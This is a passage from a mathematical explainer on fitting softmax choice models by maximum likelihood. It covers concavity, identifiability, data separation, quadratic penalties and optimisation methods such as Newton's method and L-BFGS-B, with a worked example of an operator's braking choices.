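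This proof shows that, with z equal to minus the penalties, the softmax probabilities maximize entropy minus expected penalty. For the operator with weights (2,3), always slowing down scores −5, because the penalty is 5 and the entropy is zero. Choosing all three actions equally often scores −5.67 + 1.10 = −4.57. The softmax probabilities score −5.42 + 0.98 = −4.45, which is the log-sum-exp value from before. Gao and Pavel note that the same expression appears in physics as free energy. The identity holds for every softmax model, so it is not evidence that an operator values variety.

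It also shows how closely log-sum-exp approximates the maximum. Since the entropy lies between zero and ln N, lse(z) is at least the largest z_b and exceeds it by at most ln N, as *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) derives. The difference is at most 1.10 for the operator's three actions and 6.09 for the 441 in the driving study.

### The gradient compares expected and observed features

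The gradient of ℓ is the vector of its slopes with respect to each weight. Differentiating the log-likelihood gives

∇ℓ(w) = Σ_i [ Σ_b p(b | s_i, w)·f(s_i,b) − f(s_i,a_i) ].

For each choice, the inner sum is the expected feature vector under the model with weights w, and f(s_i,a_i) is the feature vector of the action taken. The gradient is therefore the expected features minus the observed ones, summed over all choices. If the expected risk under the model is higher than the risk the chooser accepted, increasing the weight on risk improves the fit.

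At zero weights, the operator takes each action with probability 1/3, so the expected risk of one choice is (0 + 1 + 3)/3 = 1.33 and the expected cost is (2 + 1 + 0)/3 = 1. Over ten choices, the expected totals are 13.33 and 10, while the observed totals are 11 and 11. The gradient is the expected totals minus the observed totals, or (2.33, −1). A small increase in the weight on risk or a small decrease in the weight on cost would therefore raise the log-likelihood.

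The second direction is misleading if followed too far, because the gradient describes the log-likelihood only near the point where it is computed. The best weights include a positive weight on cost, because the effect of one weight depends on the value of the other.

At a maximum the gradient is zero, so the expected total of every feature equals its observed total. Bierlaire states this condition for the attributes of the chosen options in a sample. In the operator's case, the probabilities must give an average risk of 1.1 and an average cost of 1.1 and must add up to one. The only solution is 0.3 for braking, 0.5 for slowing down and 0.2 for continuing. These are the observed frequencies, and the weights (1.43, 1.94) produce them.

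The match is perfect here because there are two weights and only three actions. The driving study had five weights and 441 actions. Matching five totals constrains only a small part of the distribution, and the softmax formula determines the rest. A fitted model can therefore match the average turning penalty exactly and still be wrong about how often drivers turn sharply.

The condition is weaker when the analyst rules out negative weights. Where this restriction holds a weight at zero, the slope can be negative, so the observed total may exceed the expected total. In the driving fits that gave zero weight to missing the target speed, the drivers' controls led to at least as much departure from that speed as would be expected under the model with no penalty for it.

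### The Hessian is minus a sum of covariances

The Hessian of the log-likelihood follows from that of log-sum-exp. For each observation, the matrix diag(p) − pp′ gives the variance of any quantity that depends on the action, and the quantities that matter here are the features. The result is

∇²ℓ(w) = −Σ_i Cov(f(s_i,b)),

where Cov is the covariance matrix of the feature vector when b follows the model's probabilities p(b | s_i, w). Its diagonal contains the variance of each feature, and the other entries contain the covariances between pairs of features. For any direction v in weight space, the curvature of ℓ is minus the sum of the variances of v·f(s_i,b). It is never positive, so the formula is also a direct proof of the theorem.

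At zero weights, the operator's mean squared risk is (0 + 1 + 9)/3 = 10/3. Subtracting the squared mean, 16/9, leaves a variance of 14/9. The variance of the cost is 5/3 − 1 = 2/3. The mean product of risk and cost is 1/3, and subtracting the product of the means, 4/3, gives a covariance of −1. The ten choices were all made in the same situation, so the Hessian is

−10 × [[14/9, −1], [−1, 2/3]].

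The curvature differs greatly between directions. The variance per choice is 14/9 in the direction (1,0), which changes only the weight on risk. It is only 2/9 in the direction (2,3), where it is the variance of 6, 5 and 6, even though this step is more than three times as long. Moving from zero weights towards (2,3) raises all three penalties by similar amounts, so the probabilities change slowly. The log-likelihood therefore varies only between −10.99 and −10.44 at (0,0), (1, 1.5) and (2,3), but falls to −14.49 at (1,0).

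When a feature hardly varies between actions, a sample adds little curvature to the log-likelihood in the direction of that feature's weight. In most samples from the driving study, the obstacle feature hardly varies between actions, so those samples contain almost no information about its weight B.

The Hessian does not depend on which actions the chooser took. Those actions enter the log-likelihood only through the terms −w·f(s_i,a_i), which are linear in w, so their second derivatives are zero. Suppose another operator faced the same situation ten times and braked every time. The observed totals would be 0 units of risk and 20 of cost, so the gradient at zero weights would be (13.33, −10) instead of (2.33, −1). The Hessian would be the same, because the two log-likelihoods differ by 9w₂ − 11w₁, which is linear in w.

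An analyst who knows the situations and the features can therefore compute the curvature at any weights before observing the choices. The choices determine where the maximum lies, so they still affect the curvature at the fitted weights.

In his 1976 survey, McFadden notes that the Hessian does not depend on the observed responses, calls the log-likelihood strictly concave, and concludes that efficient computer programs can find the estimates. Beyond the theorem, strict concavity requires the features to vary enough between the available actions. *Choice-Model-Assisted Q-learning for Delayed-Feedback Revenue Management* (2026) states this condition explicitly. The operator's data barely meet it, because the determinant of the covariance matrix at zero weights is only 1/27, and a determinant of zero would mean that the log-likelihood had no curvature in some direction.

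### Why every local maximum is global

A local maximum of ℓ is a point where ℓ is at least as high as at every nearby point. Suppose w is a local maximum and some other vector u, possibly far away, has a higher log-likelihood. By concavity, ℓ(t·u + (1−t)·w) is at least t·ℓ(u) + (1−t)·ℓ(w), which is higher than ℓ(w) whenever 0 < t ≤ 1. Making t small brings t·u + (1−t)·w as close to w as we like, so some points near w have a higher log-likelihood than w. This contradicts the assumption that w is a local maximum, so no such u exists.

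The argument also works when the weights must be non-negative, because every vector on the line segment between two non-negative vectors is also non-negative. It does not show that a maximum exists or is unique. University of Washington's *Why is the log likelihood of logistic regression concave?* (2015) points out that, with two options, several vectors can share the highest log-likelihood.

The graph of a concave function also lies on or below each of its tangent planes. If the gradient is zero at some point, the tangent plane there is level, so no other point can be higher. The gradient of the log-likelihood is zero when the expected features match the observed ones, so an observer who finds weights that produce this match has maximized the likelihood and can stop searching.

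Even a gradient that is not zero limits where better weights can be. The tangent plane at zero weights gives

ℓ(w) ≤ −10.99 + 2.33w₁ − w₂

for every w. A weight vector can only beat zero weights if w₂ is less than 2.33 times w₁. The vector (1,3) fails this test, and its log-likelihood is in fact −17.49. One gradient has ruled out half of the plane. Without concavity, the slope at zero would give no information about distant points.

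### Concavity holds whether or not the model is true

The proofs rely only on the softmax formula, the features and a finite action set, so they hold however the chooser made the decisions. If the operator had ignored risk and cost and followed a timetable with three brakings, five slowdowns and two continuations, the feature totals would still be 11 and 11. The log-likelihood would be the same function, with its peak at (1.43, 1.94). The near-identical samples in the driving data don't affect concavity either, because the sum of their log-probabilities is still concave.

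McFadden remarks that analysts can use or misuse the logit model without any theory of choice behind it. Finding the global maximum shows that no other weights in the same model fit better, but it provides no evidence that the model describes the chooser.

Jensen and colleagues write that convex optimisation guarantees they can compute the most likely model. The guarantee covers only models with their five features and a given preview time. Concavity in the weights gives no information about preview times they did not try.

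## When the best-fitting weights exist and are unique

The operator's log-likelihood has a single peak at (1.43, 1.94), but concavity alone does not guarantee a unique maximum. A constant function is concave and reaches its maximum at every point, while a sloping straight line is concave and has no maximum. The log-likelihood of an additive softmax model can likewise be maximized at many points or at none, depending on the features and the choices.

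### Flat directions

The curvature of ℓ in a direction v is minus the sum, over the observed situations, of the variance of v·f(s_i,b). Every action has a positive probability, so the variance for a situation is zero only if v·f(s_i,b) is the same for every action b in A(s_i). If this holds in every observed situation, moving the weights any distance along v changes none of the choice probabilities, so ℓ stays constant.

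This condition on v does not involve w. A direction with zero curvature at one weight vector is therefore flat everywhere, and if there are no flat directions, ℓ is strictly concave everywhere. *Likelihood Inference in Exponential Families and Directions of Recession* (Geyer, 2009) proves this for exponential families in general. Strict concavity rules out a second maximum, because if two different vectors both maximised ℓ, concavity would make ℓ constant on the line segment between them, and their difference would be a flat direction.

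We can find flat directions by choosing a reference action in each action set and subtracting its feature vector from those of the other actions. The differences form the rows of a matrix D, with one column per feature. A direction v is flat exactly when D·v = 0, so the weights are identified exactly when the rank of D equals the number of weights. For the operator, with slowing down as the reference, the rows are (−1, 1) for braking and (2, −1) for continuing. Neither row is a multiple of the other, so the rank is 2 and both weights are identified.

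*Statistical ranking with dynamic covariates* (Dong, Han and colleagues, 2024) proves the corresponding condition for a larger model in which each competitor in a race or match also has an unknown ability. *Parameter estimation in softmax decision-making models with linear objective functions* (Reverdy and Leonard, 2015) states a version of it for models of human decisions.

An action set with N actions contributes at most N − 1 independent rows, and repeating the same situation adds no more. The operator's single situation can therefore identify at most two weights, even if the observer watches a thousand choices. To fit a weight on a third feature, the observer would need a situation with different features.

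A feature that describes only the situation, such as the density of fog, has the same value for every action, so any weight on it fits the choices equally well. If fog makes risk matter more to the operator, the observer can still fit a weight to the product of fog and risk, which differs between actions. McFadden describes a related case, in which a characteristic of the chooser has a separate coefficient for each of two options. Only the difference between the coefficients affects the choice, so the analyst has to add a convention, such as making them sum to zero.

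Two features that always change in proportion also produce a flat direction. If a vehicle burns 0.08 litres of fuel per kilometre whatever the driver does, the two weights affect the penalty only through the weight on distance plus 0.08 times the weight on fuel. Raising the weight on fuel by 1 and lowering the weight on distance by 0.08 therefore leaves the penalty and the likelihood unchanged.

Flat directions can be hard to spot in larger models. In *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data*, Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander (2019) extend the softmax model so that each item on a list can raise or lower the utility of every other item. Utility is linear in these pairwise effects, so the log-likelihood is concave. But they prove that choices from lists of a single size never identify the effects, no matter how many choices there are. With three items, the model has five free parameters,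 but the list of all three provides only two independent rows.

All the maximising vectors give the same probabilities for the observed situations, so Geyer regards flat directions as at worst a computational nuisance. But they are a problem for an observer who wants to know the weights themselves, or to predict choices between a petrol car and an electric one, where distance and fuel no longer vary together.

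### Weights and temperature

Choices determine only the ratio of the weights to the temperature T, so an operator with weights (2, 3) and a temperature of 1 has the same choice probabilities as one with weights (20, 30) and a temperature of 10. If one operator's fitted weights are twice another's, the first may care more about both risk and cost, or may choose less noisily.

If the observer fits the weights w and β = 1/T together, the best fits to the operator's choices are all the combinations for which β·w = (1.43, 1.94). Plotted as one weight against β, these combinations form a hyperbola. The maxima of a concave function form a convex set, because the function can't fall below its maximum between two of them. A hyperbola is not a convex set, so ℓ cannot be concave in w and β jointly.

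The log-likelihood reaches its maximum of −10.30 both at β = 0.5 with weights (2.85, 3.88) and at β = 2 with weights (0.71, 0.97). Halfway between them, at β = 1.25 with weights (1.78, 2.42), it dips to −10.50.

Fitting T instead of β turns the hyperbola into a straight ray but doesn't make ℓ concave. With the weights held at (1.43, 1.94), ℓ falls from −10.30 at T = 1 and levels off at −10.99 as T grows. A concave function can't do this, because once it starts to fall it must keep falling at least as fast.

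The usual convention, T = 1, keeps ℓ concave. Setting one weight to 1 and fitting the temperature also fixes the scale, but β then multiplies the other unknown weights, so ℓ is again not concave. The temperature can be fitted by itself when the penalties are known, for instance as sums of money. Reverdy and Leonard show that 1/T is then an ordinary weight on a single known feature.

### Separation

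Even a strictly concave log-likelihood may have no maximum. Suppose that some direction v makes every chosen action at least as cheap as all its rivals, and strictly cheaper than at least one rival in at least one situation:

v·f(s_i,a_i) ≤ v·f(s_i,b) for every choice i and every b in A(s_i), with < at least once.

The data are then separated. The log-probability of choice i is minus the logarithm of the sum, over all b, of exp(−w·(f(s_i,b) − f(s_i,a_i))). As w moves in the direction v, at least one of these exponentials shrinks and none grows, so ℓ increases. This holds for every starting w, so no finite w maximizes ℓ.

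The operator's data are separated if at least one of the three actions never occurs. For each case, the table gives a direction and how much one step in that direction adds to each penalty.

| Action never taken | Direction (risk, cost) | Brake | Slow down | Continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking | (1, 2) | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Slowing down | (−2, −3) | −6 | −5 | −6 |
| Continuing | (1, 1) | 2 | 2 | 3 |

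Suppose an operator brakes four times, slows down six times and never continues. The observed odds of slowing down against braking are 6 to 4, which makes w₂ − w₁ = 0.41. With this difference held fixed, ℓ is −9.59 when w₁ = 1, −6.79 when w₁ = 5 and −6.7305 when w₁ = 10. As w₁ grows, ℓ approaches −6.7301 but never reaches it. The limiting probabilities of 0.4, 0.6 and 0 match the observed frequencies, but no finite weights give an action a probability of zero.

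At a maximum, the expected features equal the observed average. For any finite weights, the expected features are an average of (0,2), (1,1) and (3,0) with a positive share for each point, so they lie strictly inside the triangle with these corners. The original ten choices average (1.1, 1.1), which is inside the triangle. If the operator never continues, the observed average lies on the edge between braking and slowing down, so no finite weights can match it. For larger action sets, the convex hull of the feature vectors replaces the triangle.

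With several situations, the observed total has to lie inside the sum of their hulls. Some actions can then go unchosen without causing separation. In the simulator study, the fits did not require drivers to try all 441 combinations of controls at every instant, which would have been impossible.

The converse also holds. If the data are not separated, a finite maximum exists. Every direction that is not flat then gives some chosen action a higher cost than one of its alternatives, so the probability of that choice approaches zero as the weights move along that direction. For the operator's original data, the smallest height of the triangle is 0.277. The highest and lowest action costs therefore differ by at least 0.277 in any direction of length 1, and the operator took the highest-cost action at least twice. This makes ℓ(w) at most −0.277 times the length of w. Any vector longer than 40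 therefore has a lower log-likelihood than zero weights, and because ℓ is continuous, it has a maximum among the vectors of length 40 or less. Geyer's general theorem is that a maximum exists exactly when every direction along which ℓ never falls is flat.

Requiring non-negative weights can remove the separating direction. If an operator brakes six times, continues four times and never slows down, the unrestricted fit drives both weights towards minus infinity. With the restriction, the best fit is finite, at (0.09, 0), but it gives slowing down a probability of 0.34. The restricted model can't describe someone who avoids the compromise, which is easy to miss because the best-fitting weights are finite.

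*On the existence of maximum likelihood estimates in logistic regression models* (Albert and Anderson, 1984) gave the standard classification, and *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate* (Candès and Sur, 2018) summarises it for the two-action case. Separation is complete if some direction gives every chosen action a strictly lower cost than the alternative. It is quasi-complete if no direction does this, but some direction gives every chosen action a lower or equal cost, with some ties. If neither holds, the data overlap and the maximum exists. The operator who never continues is a quasi-complete case, because the direction (1, 1) leaves braking and slowing down tied.

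Candès and Sur detect separation with a linear program that also works for larger action sets. It chooses v to maximise the sum of v·(f(s_i,b) − f(s_i,a_i)) over all choices and rivals, while keeping every term non-negative and every component of v between −1 and 1. If the maximum is zero, there is no separation. For the operator who never continues, the maximum is 10, at v = (1, 1). According to the SAS manual page *Existence of Maximum Likelihood Estimates*, the software's logistic procedure does not run such a check for conditional logistic regression, which has the same likelihood as the softmax model when the chooser takes one action from each set.

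### How much data a finite maximum needs

Consistent choosers are more likely to produce separated data. If the operator's true weights are (2, 3), the probability that at least one of the three actions is never chosen in ten choices is 0.18. Doubling the weights or halving the temperature raises this probability to 0.56. With 100 choices, it is negligible in both cases.

More features also make separation more likely, because more directions might separate the data. Candès and Sur quantified this effect for choices between two options whose features follow a normal distribution, with the numbers of choices and features growing together at a fixed ratio. Below a threshold ratio of features to choices, the probability that a finite maximum exists tends to one, and above it the probability tends to zero. The threshold is 1/2 if the choices are unrelated to the features and split evenly, in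 line with an older result by Thomas Cover. It is 0.255 if one option has a probability of 0.9 whatever the features. The threshold falls to zero as the features predict the choices better.

They checked this by simulation, with 4,000 choices per data set and 50 data sets per setting. In the 0.9 case, every data set had a finite maximum when there were fewer than 0.24 features per choice, and none did above 0.28. So the transition is sharp at realistic sample sizes, at least for features of this kind. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimate* (2019) extends the result to a wider family of feature distributions and to other two-option models. *Finite-sample performance of the maximum likelihood estimator in logistic regression* (2024) finds that the number of choices must be at least of the order of the number of features times the signal strength. An observer with ten times as many choices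 as features can therefore still get separated data if the choices are predictable enough.

For more than two options, Dong and colleagues give a single condition that covers both existence and uniqueness. Their data are complete rankings, which the model treats as a series of choices from a shrinking list. A unique maximum exists exactly when every direction that changes the model favours some competitor over one that finished ahead of it in at least one ranking. In the terms used here, every non-zero v must give some chosen action a higher cost than one of its alternatives.

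Separation can also occur when the noise is not Gumbel. Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia (2012), in *Random Utility Theory for Social Choice*, study rankings in which each alternative has its own utility and the noise can follow other distributions, including the normal. With one utility fixed at zero, the set of best fits is bounded if and only if, for every split of the alternatives into two groups, each group has a member that some voter ranks above a member of the other. This condition fails if every voter ranks the same alternative first.

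### Quadratic penalties and priors

The usual remedy is to maximise

ℓ(w) − (λ/2)·|w|²

instead of ℓ(w), where |w|² is the sum of the squared weights and λ is a positive number chosen by the analyst. This function always has exactly one maximum, and it is finite. The added term has curvature −λ in every direction, so the sum is strictly concave and cannot have two maxima. To see that it has one, note that ℓ is never positive, because it is a sum of logarithms of probabilities. The function is therefore at most −(λ/2)·|w|². At zero weights it equals −Σ ln N_i, where N_i is the number of actions in situation s_i. Any vector that does at least as well must satisfy |w|² ≤ (2/λ)·Σ ln N_i. This is a closed, bounded region, so the function has a maximum there. The proof works for any features and any choices, including separated ones.

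The same formula results from a prior, a probability distribution over the weights before any data arrive. If each weight has an independent normal prior with mean zero and variance 1/λ, the logarithm of the joint prior is −(λ/2)·|w|² plus a constant. The penalised fit is then the most probable weight vector given the data, which Reverdy and Leonard call the maximum a posteriori estimate.

Only the penalty determines the fit along a flat direction, so the fitted vector has no component in that direction. Seshadri and colleagues recommend a quadratic penalty for this. But if two features are identical, each gets half of their joint weight, and that equal split is not evidence about the chooser. The penalty also depends on units. Measuring cost in cents instead of euros makes the weight on cost smaller and the penalty on it much weaker.

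When there are more features than comparisons, the rank condition must fail. Liu, Lin and colleagues (*High-dimensional covariate-assisted ranking*, 2026) assume instead that at most d₀ of the weights differ from zero. The difference between two such weight vectors has at most 2d₀ non-zero entries, so it is enough that no direction with that few non-zero entries is flat. They penalise the sum of the absolute values of the weights, which sets many weights exactly to zero. Unlike the quadratic penalty, this penalty is not strictly concave and does not guarantee uniqueness by itself. They prove that the probability of a unique estimate tends to one under further conditions on the features and on which competitors meet.

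The price of a penalty is bias towards zero, and it can be steep. These are the fits to the operator's original ten choices:

| λ | Weight on risk | Weight on cost | Brake | Slow down | Continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.43 | 1.94 | 0.300 | 0.500 | 0.200 |
| 0.01 | 1.36 | 1.84 | 0.305 | 0.492 | 0.203 |
| 0.1 | 0.97 | 1.25 | 0.335 | 0.443 | 0.222 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.381 | 0.363 | 0.256 |

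At λ = 1 the weight on cost is smaller than the weight on risk, and braking becomes the most likely action, although the operator slowed down most often. The penalty shrinks the weights most in directions where ℓ has little curvature. For the operator, that is roughly the direction (2, 3), in which both weights grow together.

Unpenalised estimates are biased in the opposite direction. Reverdy and Leonard simulated a chooser with ten options and a true weight of 4, and the average estimate was too high with fewer than about 50 choices. A small penalty may therefore bring the estimate closer to the truth. Other methods correct the unpenalised estimate directly when there are many features, but *Jeffreys-prior penalty for high-dimensional logistic regression* (2023) points out that they do not apply when no finite estimate exists.

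With separated data, the size of the fitted weights depends mainly on the analyst's choice of λ. For the operator who braked four times, slowed down six times and never continued, the fitted weight on risk is 2.35 with λ = 0.1, 4.46 with λ = 0.01 and 6.50 with λ = 0.001.

Geyer suggests giving a lower limit instead of a single estimate. With w₂ − w₁ fixed at 0.41, the probability of ten choices with no continuations is 5% when the weight on risk is 0.95, and it rises as that weight increases. The 95% confidence interval for the weight therefore runs from 0.95 to infinity. At a weight of 0.95, the operator would continue about a quarter of the time.

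## Computing the global optimum

The operator's example is small enough to solve by hand. Its fitted probabilities equal the observed frequencies, so the log-odds give two linear equations. The operator slows down 5/3 times as often as braking, so w₂ − w₁ = ln(5/3) = 0.511, and 5/2 times as often as continuing, so 2w₁ − w₂ = ln(5/2) = 0.916. Adding the equations gives w₁ = 1.427, and then w₂ = 1.938. The log-likelihood is 3 ln 0.3 + 5 ln 0.5 + 2 ln 0.2 = −10.30. With five weights and 441 actions, this shortcut isn't available, and a computer has to search for the maximum.

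### The fit as a convex programme

A convex programme is the task of minimising a convex function over a convex set. Since ℓ is concave, the fit has this form:

minimise −ℓ(w) subject to w_k ≥ 0 for every feature k.

The constraint makes sense only if the chooser never wants more of any feature for its own sake. If a feature could also attract the chooser, the observer should leave its weight unconstrained. The programme is convex with or without the constraint.

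Any algorithm for this task has to evaluate log-sum-exp, and the obvious way of doing so can fail. In ordinary double precision, exponentials overflow above about e⁷⁰⁹ and round to zero below about e⁻⁷⁴⁵. At weights (500, 500) the operator's penalties are 1000, 1000 and 1500, so all three exponentials round to zero and the logarithm of their sum is minus infinity. The remedy is to subtract the largest number, m, before taking exponentials and to add it back afterwards:

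lse(z) = m + ln Σ_b exp(z_b − m).

This identity is exact. The largest exponent is now zero, so the sum lies between 1 and the number of actions. In the example, it gives −1000 + ln 2 = −999.31. A search can try weights as large as 500 before it reaches realistic ones.

### Gradient ascent and the step size

Gradient ascent repeats the update w ← w + η∇ℓ(w), where η > 0 is the step size. (Most papers minimise −ℓ and call the same method gradient descent.) Each step computes the penalty of every available action in every observed situation, then compares expected with observed features. This takes time proportional to Z·K, where Z is the total number of actions listed over all situations and K is the number of weights. One second of the driving data has 60 × 441 = 26,460 listed actions, so a gradient for five weights takes a few hundred thousand multiplications.

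A safe step size follows from the curvature. The variance of a quantity is at most a quarter of its squared range, so the curvature of ℓ never exceeds

L = Σ_i d_i²/4

in any direction, where d_i is the largest distance between two feature vectors in situation s_i. For the operator, braking and continuing are √13 apart, and ten choices give L = 32.5. As Meng, Orvieto and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Descent on Logistic Regression with Non-Separable Data and Large Step Sizes*, recall from classical theory, any fixed step size below 2/L leads to the optimum from any starting point. Here that limit is 0.062.

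Gradient ascent can lower even a concave log-likelihood if the step size is too large. With η = 1, the operator's log-likelihood falls from −10.99 at zero weights to −35.0 after one step and −242 after two, because each step moves in an uphill direction but overshoots the maximum.

Meng and colleagues studied such failures for choices between two options with overlapping data. Let λ be the largest curvature at the optimum, which can be much smaller than L. With a step size above 2/λ, the optimum is unstable even for a search that starts next to it. With one weight, any step size up to 1/λ converges from every starting point, but for each value between 1/λ and 2/λ they construct a data set on which the search settles into a cycle and never reaches the optimum, even though the log-likelihood is concave. With more weights, cycles can occur even below 1/λ. In one simulation with 12 random examples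 and four features, the same step size led to a cycle of two points from a large starting vector and a cycle of eight from a small one.

The safe step, η = 1/L, also has a drawback because it converges slowly where the curvature is low. At the operator's optimum, the curvature is 15.6 in the steepest direction and 0.19 in the flattest direction, roughly (2, 3). Each step removes only 0.6% of the remaining error in the flattest direction, so halving that error takes about 117 steps.

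### Newton's method and the line search

Newton's method also uses the Hessian. It replaces ℓ by the quadratic function with the same value, gradient and curvature at the current point, and moves to the maximum of that function:

w ← w + d, where −∇²ℓ(w)·d = ∇ℓ(w).

For the operator at zero weights, the gradient and Hessian from the concavity section give the step d = (1.5, 2.1), which alone comes close to the optimum.

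| Newton steps | Weight on risk | Weight on cost | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −10.9861 |
| 1 | 1.5000 | 2.1000 | −10.3059 |
| 2 | 1.4246 | 1.9334 | −10.2965 |
| 3 | 1.4271 | 1.9379 | −10.2965 |

The distance to the optimum is 0.18 after one step and 0.005 after two. Near the optimum, each error is roughly proportional to the square of the previous one, so the number of correct digits about doubles with each step. Changing a feature's units does not affect the path, but it can slow gradient ascent badly.

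Each Newton step takes more computation than a gradient descent step, because building the Hessian takes on the order of Z·K² operations and solving the equations takes on the order of K³. The extra computation is trivial with five weights, but with ten thousand the Hessian has a hundred million entries. In a test on logistic regression, *Advancing Multi-Secant Quasi-Newton Methods for General Convex Functions* (2025) reports that Newton's method took 11 steps in every setting to shrink the gradient by a factor of 10,000, while gradient descent took 2,002 to 2,357.

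Starting at zero worked well partly by luck. From weights (1, 0), the full Newton step goes to (−1.27, −0.77) and lowers the log-likelihood from −14.49 to −18.07, though the next steps recover. From (3, 0), it goes to about (−1678, −1671), where the log-likelihood is about −13,500. There the model gives continuing a probability of 1 to within rounding error, so the computed Hessian is zero and the next step can't be computed. The step from (3, 0) is so long because continuing has a probability of only 0.0001 there, which makes ℓ nearly flat in one direction, and the quadratic approximation extends this flatness much too far. Doikov (2023) points out in *Minimizing Quasi-Self-Concordant Functions by Gradient Regularization of Newton Method* that the pure Newton step can fail even on strongly convex functions.

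A backtracking line search fixes this. When ℓ is strictly concave, the Newton direction d points uphill because the slope along it, d′(−∇²ℓ)d, is positive, so a short enough step raises ℓ. Backtracking tries the full step first, then halves it until the gain is at least a small fraction, such as 1/10,000, of the slope times the fraction of the step taken. From (3, 0), it halves the step eight times, to 1/256 of its full length, and the log-likelihood rises from −33.49 to −20.88. If a finite, unique maximum exists, Newton's method with backtracking reaches it from any start, and near the optimum it accepts full steps and converges quickly again.

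Other safeguards avoid the trial steps. *Generalized Self-Concordant Functions* (2017) derives an explicit formula for shortening each Newton step and applies it to logistic regression. Doikov instead adds M·|∇ℓ| to the diagonal of minus the Hessian, where M limits the relative rate at which the curvature can change. For the softmax model, M can be the largest distance between two feature vectors in one action set, however many choices there are. The number of steps then grows only with the logarithm of the desired accuracy, and the proof also covers convex constraints such as non-negative weights. However, the M used for this guarantee can make the steps very short. For the operator, M is √13 and the first step from zero goes to (0.09, −0.005), while the plain Newton step goes to (1.5, 2.1).

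### L-BFGS-B and conic solvers

L-BFGS-B is a compromise between the two methods. It computes only gradients and estimates the curvature from how the gradient changed over the last few steps (ten by default in the Python library SciPy). Storing m past steps adds work proportional to m·K and avoids building or solving a K × K matrix. The final B stands for "bounds", because the method directly accepts a lower limit of zero on each weight. Jensen and colleagues fitted their non-negative driving weights with SciPy's optimisation module, which includes L-BFGS-B.

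The convergence theory for L-BFGS is more complicated than for Newton's method. According to *Quasi-Newton Methods* (2016), it is far harder to prove that BFGS, the full-memory version, converges from any starting point with an inexact line search than to prove the same for scaled gradient methods. *On the Estimation of Multinomial Logit and Nested Logit Models* reports that L-BFGS-B found the optimum in 168 of 180 simulated softmax problems. The 12 problems where it failed all had 20 or 50 features. The algorithm probably stopped too early on these, because average running times were under three minutes, well below the one-hour limit, and every local maximum of the log-likelihood is a global one.

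The competing method in those tests solved all 180 problems. It replaces each log-sum-exp with a new variable t_i and the constraint Σ_b exp(−w·f(s_i,b) − t_i) ≤ 1. Maximising the sum of −w·f(s_i,a_i) − t_i pushes every t_i down until its constraint holds with equality, so the solution is the same as for the original problem. The new objective is linear, and all the curvature is in exponential cone constraints, a standard form for which commercial solvers have interior-point methods. The number of steps is on the order of √Z times the logarithm of the desired accuracy. On the largest problems with 50 features, the method took 17 seconds on average, compared with 165 for L-BFGS-B.

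These times come from simulated choosers who picked at random, so they are a weak guide to times on real choices. The observer can check any algorithm's weights by computing the gradient there, but a small gradient guarantees that the weights are close to the optimum only where ℓ has enough curvature. Near the operator's optimum, a gradient of length 0.01 can still leave an error of 0.05 in the flat direction.

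### When a fitted weight is zero

If the weights must be non-negative, the gradient need not be zero at the best fit. A vector w ≥ 0 is optimal exactly when every feature k meets one of two conditions:

- w_k > 0, and the expected total of the feature equals the observed total;
- w_k = 0, and the expected total is at most the observed total.

These conditions are sufficient because ℓ lies on or below its tangent plane at w, so ℓ(u) ≤ ℓ(w) + ∇ℓ(w)·(u − w) for every u. Under the conditions, ∇ℓ(w)·w is zero and ∇ℓ(w)·u is at most zero for every u ≥ 0, so ℓ(u) ≤ ℓ(w) for every permitted u.

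The operator who brakes six times, continues four times and never slows down has a fitted weight of zero on cost. At the best non-negative weights, the expected risk equals the observed risk of 12, but the expected cost is 10.9, below the observed cost of 12.

The same reasoning shows what the zero speed weight in the driving study can mean. With a preview of 1.2 seconds, the speed feature for a car at speed v is

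(v + 1.2u₁ − 20)² = (v − 20)² + 2.4(v − 20)u₁ + 1.44u₁².

The first term is the same for every action and drops out of the softmax. The last is a multiple of the acceleration feature, whose total the model already matches if the feature's weight D is positive. That leaves the middle term. Acceleration has little effect on the other features, so with C = 0 the model predicts that drivers speed up and slow down about equally, and the middle terms should add up to about zero. The fitted C is therefore zero when the observed sum of (v − 20)u₁ is about zero or higher, that is, when the driver did not, on balance, accelerate towards 20 m/s.

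A driver who held a steady speed of either 20 or 23 m/s would produce a sum near zero, because the weight responds to speed corrections and hardly at all to the size of the error. For a driver at exactly 20 m/s, the speed feature is 1.44 times the acceleration feature, so the data cannot separate C from D. The zeros are therefore weak evidence for Jensen and colleagues' conclusion that the drivers gave the speed instruction a low priority.

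### The maximum-entropy dual

A different problem has the same solution. Suppose the observer does not assume the softmax rule and looks for the most random behaviour that is consistent with the observed feature totals. For each observed situation s_i, let q_i be any probability distribution over its actions, and let F be the observed total Σ_i f(s_i,a_i). The problem is to

maximise Σ_i H(q_i) subject to Σ_i Σ_b q_i(b)·f(s_i,b) = F,

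where H is the entropy. The constraint is the optimality condition that Bierlaire, in *Maximum likelihood estimation*, obtains by setting the derivatives of the log-likelihood to zero.

To connect the two problems, choose any weights w and consider

Σ_i H(q_i) + w·[F − Σ_i Σ_b q_i(b)·f(s_i,b)].

If the q_i satisfy the constraint, the bracket is zero and the expression equals the total entropy. Its maximum over all distributions, matching or not, is therefore at least as large as the entropy of any that match. For each situation, this maximum is the log-sum-exp of minus the penalties, by the entropy formula from the proof of convexity, and the softmax probabilities attain it. The overall maximum is

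w·F + Σ_i ln Σ_b exp(−w·f(s_i,b)) = −ℓ(w).

So the entropy of any matching behaviour is at most −ℓ(w) for every w. At the fitted weights, the softmax probabilities themselves match the totals, so their entropy equals −ℓ(w). For the operator, the entropy of (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) is 1.030, and ten times this, 10.30, is minus the maximum log-likelihood.

Each of these problems is the dual of the other. The weights are the Lagrange multipliers of the constraints, so w_k is the rate at which the maximum entropy would rise if the chooser had accepted slightly more of feature k. If the weights must be non-negative, the solution is the most random behaviour whose expected total of each feature is at most the observed total, rather than equal to it. A weight is zero whenever the expected total is below the observed total, as in the example above, where the expected cost is 10.9 units and the observed cost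 is 12.

*Entropy-Guided Multiplicative Updates* (2025) uses this duality in the other direction. It adjusts a list of shares as little as possible so that their average features match given targets. The algorithm solves for the multipliers with the same method used to fit choice weights, which is Newton's method with a backtracking line search and the maximum subtracted inside log-sum-exp.

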